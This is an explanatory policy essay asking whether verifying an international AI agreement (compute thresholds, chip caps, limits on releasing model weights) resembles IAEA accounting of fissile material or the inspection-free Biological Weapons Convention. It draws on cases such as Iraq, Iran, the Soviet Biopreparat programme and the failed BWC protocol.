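# Is advanced AI more like fissile material or like biology for verifying international agreements?

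## What does the comparison ask, and what has to be verified?

Verification means checking, by agreed or independent methods, whether a party keeps to an agreement. How well it works depends heavily on whether the forbidden activity needs something an inspector can measure. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and because a bomb needs kilograms of it, the weight is direct evidence of whether someone could build one. Weighing a flask of anthrax bacteria is almost useless because a few cells can grow into a large stock within days, in equipment that vaccine makers also own. The question for advanced AI is what an inspector could measure.

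The comparison draws on two treaties. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most states have given up nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for their fissile material, meaning the plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspection body. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recalls that the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme in breach of the BWC until defectors exposed it. Negotiators later tried to add inspections but failed for both physical and political reasons.

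Nuclear weapons require fissile material, which inspectors can measure, but the biological regime has no equivalent material to track. For AI, the obvious candidate is the specialised chip, and most people who write about AI treaties have the nuclear case in mind. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that nuclear models were dominant among proposals that deal with catastrophic risk. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, wrote that the nuclear analogy appears to have "won out" over at least fifty others, and she thinks it is misdirecting policy.

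### From chips to a working model

An AI model like those behind chatbots and coding agents is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. At first the weights are random and the output is gibberish. During training, the developer's software runs a huge amount of text, images or tasks through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

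Each step is simple arithmetic, but there are far too many steps for ordinary computers. Developers use AI chips, which are processors that do huge numbers of multiplications side by side. They wire thousands of these chips together in a data centre, a building with enough power, cooling and cabling to run them as one machine. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) describes thousands of chips running for weeks to train a leading model. By their figures, the amount of calculation used to train such models grew ten billionfold between 2010 and 2022.

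The usual name for this quantity of calculation is compute, and its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A rough estimate for a training run needs four figures:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed reached in practice × running time in seconds

If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), they perform roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These are round numbers for illustration. Chips are of interest because anyone who knows how many a site holds and how long they ran can use the same formula to calculate an upper limit on the training done there.

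When the run ends, the developer has a file of weights. Using the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less calculation per task than training it. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per weight for each fragment of text it produces, so a model with 500 billion weights needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP for an answer a thousand fragments long. The training run in the example takes as much calculation as some thirty billion such answers. At two bytes per weight, the file takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Whoever holds it can run the model on a small cluster of suitable chips and, as Lamberth and Scharre pointed out, can adapt it to a new purpose without repeating the costly training run. Some developers release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

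Two trends complicate verification. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of ability, keeps improving, so the same amount of compute achieves more each year. The line between making a model and using it has also blurred, because newer models can reason at length before they answer. Daley (2026) noted in *Proving the Negative* that this extra inference can add new capabilities without a new training run.

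### What an agreement could limit

An AI agreement could restrict several quite different things, and each would send inspectors to a different place.

The most discussed option is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Daley worked through a demanding example in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a certain size, and forbid any such run that is undeclared or unmonitored. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access when the evidence suggested a breach. Checking declared runs is easier than finding undeclared ones, because a cheat could use hidden chips or divide one run among several firms and countries so that no single site crosses the threshold.

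A cap on the number of chips would be simpler to state. Inspectors would need a register of chips and a way to find unregistered ones, but they would not need to know what any chip was calculating. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, listed nationwide inventories of dual-use items (those with both permitted and forbidden uses) among the challenges that AI treaties would plausibly share with nuclear arms control. However, a state that stayed within its cap could train whatever it liked.

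A ban on releasing model weights applies to a file. If a company posts the file on a public website, the breach is easy to see and impossible to undo. If an employee steals a copy, or a government passes one to an ally, there may be no outward sign, and counting chips would not reveal it. Ankit Panda and Chris LaRoche wrote in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Gibbons quotes, that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve.

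Limits on particular uses of AI, such as in weapons, are hard to verify because software is invisible from outside, so a "smart" weapon may look exactly like a "dumb" one. Inspectors could examine the code, but Lamberth and Scharre observed that the owner could update it after the inspection, far more quickly than it could build another missile. They suggested rules about outward behaviour instead, such as how uncrewed ships act near other vessels, but conceded that such rules would not help with AI in nuclear command and control, where an adversary has no outward behaviour to observe.

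Only the training threshold and the chip cap depend on hardware that inspectors could count, so the nuclear comparison is much more useful for those two than for the other AI agreements.

### Safeguards and arms control

Nuclear verification comes in two forms. Panda and McKeon (2026), two nuclear policy specialists, complain in their essay *Trust, but P(verify)* that people writing about AI often switch between them without noticing.

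Safeguards are the inspections and measurements the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material inside a state stays in peaceful use. Their core purpose is to detect, in good time, the diversion of enough material to matter for a bomb. Diversion is the secret transfer of declared material to a forbidden use. Arms-control verification checks whether rivals are keeping to agreed limits, such as limits on missile deployments or warhead tests. Panda and McKeon stress that it has no general form. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed very intrusive inspection, while the system for monitoring the nuclear test ban works entirely from a distance. Under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), as Wasil and colleagues describe it, inspectors from the other side stayed at certain facilities around the clock and checked every vehicle and container big enough to hide a treaty-limited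 item.

This difference matters for AI because safeguards depend on a state's promise to keep its nuclear work civilian. The NPT's non-nuclear members made that promise in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology, but neither the United States nor China has promised to do without advanced AI. An agreement between them would be a bargain between rivals, as START was. Yet if it resembled Daley's example, the daily work of verifying it would mostly be checking inventories against records, which is closer to what an IAEA inspector does. People who call for "an IAEA for AI" may therefore mean the agency's bookkeeping or the political bargain behind it, and evidence that the bookkeeping would work for AI is not evidence that the bargain would.

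### Who argues for which comparison

People who favour the nuclear comparison focus on the inputs to AI. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which very few companies can make, and the site that houses them uses power on an industrial scale, so a cheat has to gather a lot of something scarce. Lamberth and Scharre argued for restricting compute partly because the controls can work even if a few chips slip through, since a few chips do not amount to a cluster. According to Hatz's summary, Baker thought that states could make verification no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already handled, provided they concentrate on hardware and develop the methods early. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the NPT and the IAEA, along with the chemical weapons treaty and its inspectorate, as the strongest precedents for AI rules with enforceable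 duties and technical inspections.

The more careful advocates accept that chips differ from uranium. Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 case for governing compute Hatz discusses, acknowledged that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of model weights could undermine controls on hardware, but they still wanted to apply the logic of controlling an input. Panda doubts that these concessions go far enough. In a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), under the heading "fissile material is not compute", he argued that physics lets the IAEA say largely in advance how much material is dangerous, whereas an equivalent figure for compute is much harder to set. Data, training methods and system design also affect what a model can do.

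The biological comparison starts with the product, a dangerous organism. The first specimen may take skill and money to make, but after that it can be copied. Know-how spreads through papers and people, the equipment has many lawful uses, and the organism may be too small for an inspector to find. If AI is like this, counting chips is like counting fermenters, and inspectors would learn little about compliance even from an accurate count.

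Nobody appears to have defended that position at length as a claim about verification, so it has to be pieced together from arguments that were mostly about other subjects.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) come closest to stating the comparison in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They granted that the main likeness is that bombs and large models both depend on finite physical inputs, which few actors have in sufficient quantity, but they thought the differences mattered more. A power reactor can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, they argued, while the same model that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. (They overstate the nuclear half of this. France reprocesses spent fuel for civil reactors, and there would be much less need for safeguards if civil and military uses were so easy to separate.) Reactors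 and centrifuges are noticeable when they cross borders, but very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. The builders also differ. In 2023, firms produced 51 notable models and governments produced two.

Klyman and Piliero looked for better guides in biological weapons, cyberspace and outer space. They took a modest set of measures from biology: risk assessments like those for dangerous pathogen research, tiers for laboratories of concern, and separate agencies for authorising and closing laboratories. They offered the BWC as a possible model but acknowledged that no global agency inspects under it. They argued for governing conduct where containment fails, and said in the same article that governments can control compute.

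Daley addresses the physical question more directly. He draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to tell apart from civilian structures, while a single fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent. Daley writes that frontier compute "sits uneasily between the cases". A training cluster is a conspicuous industrial plant, but it may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

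Other critics of the nuclear analogy do not propose biology as a replacement. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz denied that AI has any counterpart to plutonium, since people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely and trained models are software. They would rather learn from civil standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, Manheim (2024) found the differences between the two fields much more compelling than the similarities, though he allowed that the comparison can still be useful for analysis. He argued that pathogens attack bodies, which medicine understands increasingly well, while AI could do harm through almost any system that people depend on. That may well be right, but it concerns risk and has no bearing on whether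 an inspector could find a hidden training run.

### Five tests for a countable anchor

The nuclear and biological comparisons conflict less than they seem to, because the nuclear one is mainly about how a model is made and the biological one is mainly about what happens to it afterwards. Asking five questions about the thing an inspector would count is more useful than listing similarities between whole technologies, which won't settle much.

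1. Is it necessary? A count loses its value if there is another route to the forbidden result. A nuclear bomb needs fissile material. Whether dangerous AI will always need a large cluster is less certain.
2. Can inspectors measure it? They need an amount, a known margin of error, and a method that the inspected party will tolerate. With AI the quantity of interest is often the calculation that a chip has performed, which is harder to establish than the presence of the chip.
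3. Is it hard to make in secret? One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Kahn and Horowitz regard that concentration as temporary, and point to large-scale smuggling of chips into China even while it lasts.
4. Does the same amount keep the same link to danger? The mass of plutonium that a given bomb design needs does not shrink from year to year. The compute that a given ability needs does.
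5. Does a second success need it as much as the first did? A second bomb takes about as much plutonium as the first, while a second copy of a model takes a spare drive. Timing becomes critical as a result: a regime that discovers a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model provides, as Daley put it, "information, not a warning".

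## How does counting fissile material verify a nuclear agreement?

A nuclear bomb needs atoms that split when a neutron hits them and release enough new neutrons to split others. Few isotopes (variants of an element that differ in atomic weight) can do this, and the two that matter in practice are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Both are hard to obtain. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Raising that share, called enrichment, requires separating atoms that behave alike chemically and differ in weight by just over one per cent. Plutonium barely exists in nature. It forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant has to dissolve the highly radioactive spent fuel to extract it.

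NPT members without nuclear weapons must place all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities under safeguards. Checking this took more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, by the IAEA's count. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, accept much less. They offer facilities voluntarily, and the IAEA selects some of them. In its yearly conclusion for these states, the IAEA allows that material may have been "withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

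### How much, and how soon

Inspectors cannot account for every gram, so the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material by a deadline. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure allows for material lost in processing and machining, and it differs from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

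The deadline for detecting stolen material depends on how long a state would need to turn it into metal bomb parts. The IAEA estimates this time by assuming that the state has already built and tested everything else. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary bases its detection goals on that estimate.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
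| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA still uses the one-month goal and reminded Iran of it in a July 2025 letter (IAEA, 2025). The agency can relax the goals in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

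### From declaration to conclusion

The state first declares the design of each nuclear facility, including its layout and the route that material takes through it. The IAEA and the state then divide the site into material balance areas, zones small enough for the operator to measure everything that crosses the boundary. The operator keeps a ledger for each zone, and the state sends regular reports based on those ledgers.

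The method of measurement depends on the material's form. Most power reactors hold it as fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count and identify individually, using radiation detectors to catch dummy assemblies. Reprocessing, enrichment and fuel plants handle liquids, gases and powders, so staff weigh containers, measure volumes and send samples to a laboratory. The IAEA also takes its own samples and tests the operator's instruments against known standards.

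Periodically, often once a year, the operator takes stock of everything in the zone and closes the material balance, the comparison of what should be there with what the measurements show. The difference is material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts here include anything produced in the zone, and shipments include measured waste and other recorded losses. If the material consists of separate items, MUF should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. MUF is almost never zero at plants that process loose material, because every measurement has some error.

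Inspectors then check the ledger against the state's reports and re-measure a random sample of the stock. Suppose a store holds 100 containers, each with 1 kg of plutonium. A thief who wants a significant quantity has to empty eight of them. If inspectors test 25 containers at random, they have about a 9 per cent chance of missing all eight. Their chance of detecting the theft is therefore about 91 per cent, just above the 90 per cent that the 2001 glossary lists as the agency's "high" detection probability. Inspectors also have to consider how the operator might cheat, for instance by borrowing material from another plant for the day of the visit.

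At the end of the year, the IAEA draws a conclusion about the state. The narrower conclusion is that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. The "broader conclusion" is that all nuclear material in the country stayed in peaceful use, and the agency draws it only where it has extra legal powers to look for anything the state did not declare.

### A worked balance

If a reprocessing plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,950 kg, it should have 250 kg left. If the closing inventory is 210 kg, 40 kg is unaccounted for.

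MUF = 200 + 8,000 − 7,950 − 210 = 40 kg

By the IAEA's measure, 40 kg of plutonium is enough for five bombs. The agency's glossary gives 1 per cent as the expected uncertainty (one standard error) for a material balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant. At this plant that is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. A shortfall of 40 kg is half a standard error, and even if no plutonium had been diverted, the plant would show a shortfall at least that large in about three years out of ten.

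If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years when nothing is stolen, they could set the alarm level at 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. They would then have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft of about 263 kg, which is twice the alarm level and equal to 33 significant quantities. A theft of 8 kg, or one significant quantity, would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent.

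These figures are close to those for a real plant. Lyman's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005) revisited a 1990 calculation by MIT's Marvin Miller for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which had not yet been built. Miller calculated 246 kg. According to Lyman, the IAEA had once admitted that it could not detect the loss of a single significant quantity at such plants, and had adopted a weaker goal based on what its instruments could detect. The agency later dropped that goal too, and Lyman suspected that dropping it hid the problem.

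More frequent balances help somewhat. If the error stays at 1 per cent and the plutonium in pipes and tanks is ignored, a monthly balance has a standard error of about 7 kg, and the loss that inspectors could reliably detect falls to about 22 kg, which is still almost three significant quantities. Errors also don't always cancel out over the year, because an instrument that reads slightly low in January will probably do so in June.

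Lyman's cases show how long discrepancies can last. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, material unaccounted for (MUF) had grown to about 69 kg by 1994, apparently because powder was sticking to the equipment. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the sealed boxes and measure the powder, but the operator refused until a campaign group made the matter public. The clean-up cost $100 million and took until 1996. At the nearby reprocessing plant, Japan admitted in 2003 to a cumulative gap of 206 kg, then attributed all but 59 kg to waste, radioactive decay and fuel casings. There is no evidence that anyone stole plutonium in either case, but for years the accounts could not have ruled out theft.

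This weakness mainly affects the few plants that process plutonium in bulk. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.2 per cent at an enrichment plant, and at most reactors inspectors simply count items.

### Seals, cameras and process monitoring

Inspectors can monitor the exits of a reprocessing plant even when they cannot measure the plutonium inside precisely. The plutonium sits behind thick shielding with few ways out, so an 80 kg error in the accounts does not mean that anyone could carry 80 kg out of the building. The glossary calls these measures containment and surveillance, and describes them as a complement to the accounts.

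A seal shows whether someone has opened a container. A simple seal is a wire or fibre loop closed by a uniquely marked tag, which inspectors verify later. An electronic seal continuously monitors its fibre-optic loop and records every opening in a cryptographically protected log. Cameras record what happens near the material between inspections. Radiation detectors at doorways register material leaving, and detectors at reactors that refuel while running count the spent fuel bundles as they leave the core. At research reactors, instruments can measure the temperature and flow of the cooling water. Inspectors use these measurements to calculate how much power the reactor produced and whether it could have made undeclared plutonium.

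In process monitoring, inspectors verify that a plant's pipes and tanks match the declared design, then compare the operator's running records with readings from their own equipment. A thief who takes too little plutonium to distinguish from measurement error must still move it by some route, so inspectors may notice an unexplained transfer from a tank even when they couldn't detect 8 kg missing from the annual balance.

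Seals and other monitoring do not replace measurement. A broken seal may mean theft or accidental damage, and the IAEA measures the material again to find out which. Monitoring can also be worse than its operator believes. Lyman reports that at the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium leaked from a pipe for about eight months before anyone noticed. Four years earlier, the operator had told an IAEA symposium that its near-real-time accounting was fully operational. The plant's accountants did give the first warning of the leak, after several safety instruments had failed.

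### Does the anchor stay the same?

Measurements of fissile material stay useful for decades because the material's physical properties don't change. Uranium-235 will sustain a chain reaction in fifty years exactly as it does now. The IAEA's first safeguards glossary, published in 1980, listed 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a bomb could be made, and that figure has not changed since.

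Critics think the significant quantities are too high. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg. If a competent designer needs only 4 kg, a state could divert enough for a weapon without reaching the amount the agency aims to detect. Moore calls this arguably a "hole" in the system. He says it persists because halving the figure would require inspections about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money.

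The criticism is fair, and it shows that the number depends on design skill and budgets as well as physics. But the correction is a factor of two, which inspectors could apply once. In the worked example, the standard error would double from ten significant quantities to twenty, making the problem larger but not different in kind.

Enrichment has changed much more. The large plants of the early Cold War used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps repeatedly force uranium gas through porous barriers. These plants filled enormous buildings and used as much electricity as a city. A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards, and achieves the same separation with roughly a fiftieth of the electricity. A centrifuge plant big enough for a small weapons programme can fit into an ordinary industrial hall or a tunnel.

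Lyman identified two risks from centrifuges. The operator of a declared plant that makes reactor fuel could rearrange its centrifuges to make bomb material, or a state could build a second, secret plant and feed it with undeclared uranium. Centrifuges made fissile material much easier to produce in secret, but they did not reduce the amount a bomb needs. Inspectors who find the material still know what it means, but finding it has become harder. The IAEA's two best-known failures both involve material or plants that inspectors could not reach.

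### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the fuel for its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found none missing. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections had not covered. Iraq was developing centrifuges, but it had made the most progress with huge electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned for bomb production after the 1940s.

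The accounts had been correct about the material they covered, but they were badly incomplete. A material balance compares a declared stock with a measured one, so undeclared uranium cannot show up as a shortfall. The IAEA's agreements covered all nuclear material in peaceful use, but in practice the agency had concentrated on declared material at declared sites.

In 1993 the agency began a reform, Programme 93+2, to let it verify that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state decides whether to accept. A state that accepts it reports on activities outside the ordinary accounts, such as uranium mining and fuel-cycle research, and gives inspectors access to more places. Inspectors can specify a location, wipe surfaces there with clean cotton cloth, and have a laboratory test the cloth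 for minute traces of uranium or plutonium. Handling nuclear material tends to leave such traces, so inspectors have some chance of detecting undeclared work.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol gives inspectors a chance of finding undeclared nuclear activities, but Lyman noted in 2005 that the agency's own head of safeguards had conceded it would not let them discover every one. Sampling across a whole region might detect a plant at an unknown location, but it needs separate approval from the agency's board. Most sampling therefore depends on someone having a reason to look in a particular place.

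### Iran's missing uranium

Iran's case is different because inspectors had counted the material. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a June report to its board, put Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kg on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60 per cent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that. At 60 per cent, 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

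The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June. In July, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September, Iran and the agency agreed on procedures for the inspectors' return, but Iran declared that agreement void in November. Satellite images then showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, and in February 2026 the agency asked for access. Iran refused, and a second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February.

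By June 2026 the agency had carried out one inspection, at the Bushehr power station, since the new attacks. It told its board that it could give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium. The agency and Western governments believe most of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

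Little had improved by late 2026. In June, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, expected inspectors to get into the enrichment sites under an interim deal between the United States and Iran (Pandey, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, 2026). In September, Iran rejected routine inspections under continuing attack as "irrational", according to Iranian state media (PressTV, *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression*, 2026). By 13 November, Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the nuclear facilities bombed in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Five days later, Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported Grossi as saying that Tehran now tied their return to a wider agreement. By then, inspectors had been unable to check this material for seventeen months, although the goal is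 to detect the loss of one significant quantity of it within a month.

Reuters also reported that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing started that day. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material, a problem that the accounts would not have solved. It would be very hard to lose track of a gaseous diffusion plant in this way.

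The IAEA had lost some of its knowledge of Iran's nuclear program well before the war. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had observed without ratifying, and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. The agency therefore cannot estimate how many centrifuges Iran has, because ordinary safeguards track nuclear material and not the machines that process it. This gap matters for AI because chips, like centrifuges, are production equipment. The day before the attacks, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared material and activities at several sites.

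If inspectors return, they can still weigh whatever uranium Iran shows them, because uranium-235 decays too slowly for the delay to matter. Any shortfall will be harder to interpret, because the bombing may have buried or scattered some of the material and Iran may have moved some of it. With no seals or cameras in place in the meantime, inspectors may be unable to tell a container lost under rubble from one hidden in another tunnel.

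## Why has no comparable count been possible for biological weapons?

If inspectors recover Iran's missing uranium, they can weigh it and calculate how many bombs it could make. No such calculation exists for a flask of bacteria. Article I of the BWC forbids member states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents or toxins.

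The ban therefore depends on purpose. The treaty lets a laboratory grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill bombs, even if the two cultures are identical. The drafters had a good reason for this wording, since it covers agents that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972 and that a list would have missed. But they attached no number to the word "quantities", so the treaty has no equivalent of the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium, and an inspector who found ten litres of anthrax culture would have to ask what it was for.

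In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme the next year and backed the British proposal, and in August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty. By May 2025 it had 189 members. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Only Russia has made a formal complaint, in 2022, over a baseless claim about American weapons laboratories in Ukraine.

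### Weighing something that grows

Suppose a harmless bacterium divides every half hour and never runs out of food. The number of cells after *t* hours is

cells = starting cells × 2²ᵗ

After 15 hours there have been 30 doublings, and 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. A milligram of bacteria would have become roughly a tonne.

Real cultures stop well short of this because the cells use up their nutrients and oxygen and foul the liquid they live in. The size of a stock depends on how much food and how many tanks its owner has, and hardly at all on how many cells the owner started with. An inspector who weighs the stock today learns little about how large it will be next week. If inspectors destroyed 99.9 per cent of it, the owner would need ten doublings, or five hours, to replace the loss. A state that lost 99.9 per cent of its plutonium would have to make more in its reactors, which would probably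 take years.

A state planning to cheat does not even need a stockpile. It can keep a few vials of a pathogen in a freezer, as any research institute might, and begin production when it wants weapons. Traces are also less useful in biological inspections than in nuclear ones. Highly enriched uranium on a cotton swab shows that somebody enriched uranium, but anthrax bacteria may have come from soil or livestock, where they occur naturally.

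Production tanks are also hard to use as the basis for a count, because they are common in civilian industry. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. An October progress report (UNSCOM 1995) listed the 79 Iraqi sites that the commission's biological inspectors were monitoring. They included 35 research and university sites, eight diagnostic laboratories, five vaccine or drug plants, and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. Only five of the 79 were known to have played a significant part in the weapons programme. Iraq had taken some of the programme's production tanks from a veterinary laboratory and had converted a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant. The people who ran such equipment had learned ordinary industrial microbiology.

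### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the BWC and then broke it on a scale that no other state is known to have approached. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise and did some real civilian work. Tens of thousands of people at Biopreparat and at separate military institutes worked in a programme that developed and produced biological weapons.

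In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a breach of the treaty but could not prove one, and had no right to send anyone to look. Western governments learned the real extent of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia then agreed with Britain and the United States to exchange visits, but it never opened its main military institutes to them.

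Nobody was inspecting, so this history does not prove that biological weapons are unverifiable, though people often cite it as proof. It shows that a very large programme can stay hidden for well over a decade behind plausible civilian work, and that satellites and spies were poor substitutes for access to the sites. A secret plutonium programme of that size would have needed reactors and reprocessing plants, which are much harder to disguise as a pharmaceutical business.

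### Twenty-one measures

BWC members first examined verification seriously in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended and the Gulf War drew attention to Iraq's weapons. In 1991 they set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study verification from a strictly scientific and technical standpoint. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993.

VEREX's *Report* (1993) assessed 21 possible verification measures. Some could work from a distance, such as satellite surveillance, reading a country's scientific publications, and collecting declarations about its facilities. Others required people on site to interview staff, identify key equipment, audit records, take samples or carry out medical examinations. For each measure, the experts asked how much information it would provide, whether it could separate forbidden from permitted work, how much it would cost, and to what extent it would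 expose commercial secrets.

The experts concluded that no single measure could determine whether a state was breaking the treaty, and that some measures by their nature could not distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. Combinations seemed better, and declarations were most often paired with other measures because an inspector on a visit needs a statement to check. The experts thought some of the measures would strengthen the treaty, but they did not promise anything like the IAEA's detection goals. A paper attached to their report noted that many measures would first require agreed lists of the types and quantities of agents, and that such lists were difficult to draw up.

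VEREX also heard about two practice inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant and one by Britain at a pilot plant for pharmaceuticals. The countries reported that the access they gave did not compromise commercial secrets. Two friendly exercises are not much evidence, but they count against the claim that inspections would always expose a drug company's secrets.

### The protocol

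In 1994 the treaty's members created another body, the Ad Hoc Group, to negotiate a legally binding protocol. An international organisation would have collected declarations, visited declared facilities and investigated suspicious ones. The group met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, describe a draft so full of disputed wording that its last version had 1,222 opening square brackets and 1,221 closing ones. (Lennane and Borrie had both taken part in the talks as diplomats.)

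Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian ambassador who had chaired both groups, offered a compromise text in the spring of 2001. The United States rejected it that July. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that the traditional approach to arms control "is not a workable structure for biological weapons" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). He argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. According to Revill and colleagues, the American government also worried about exposing secret research into protection against biological attack, and the country's drug and biotechnology companies feared that inspectors would steal their trade secrets.

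Other governments blamed Washington, some harshly, but several had doubts of their own. Most Western delegations had already stopped using the word "verification" and talked instead of "enhancing confidence" in compliance. China, Cuba, Iran, Pakistan and three other states wanted to abandon Tóth's compromise and go back to the bracketed draft.

States also disagreed for years about export controls. In Article X of the treaty, they promised the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and materials for peaceful purposes. Many developing countries hold that Western suppliers' export controls violate that promise, while the suppliers see the controls as a way of upholding the treaty's main ban. Inspections became part of the bargaining over this dispute, so a state could block them because of export controls, regardless of whether the inspections would work.

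Formal talks on verification did not restart until 2022, when a review conference set up a new working group. Verification is only one of seven subjects in its remit, as the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) sets out. By the end of the group's penultimate session on 21 August 2026, the treaty's support staff had marked 93.5 per cent of the draft text green (agreed) or yellow, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

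The only thing the delegates had nearly agreed on about verification was a list of topics that later discussions might cover. They were also still arguing over sanctions and limits on transfers. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding".

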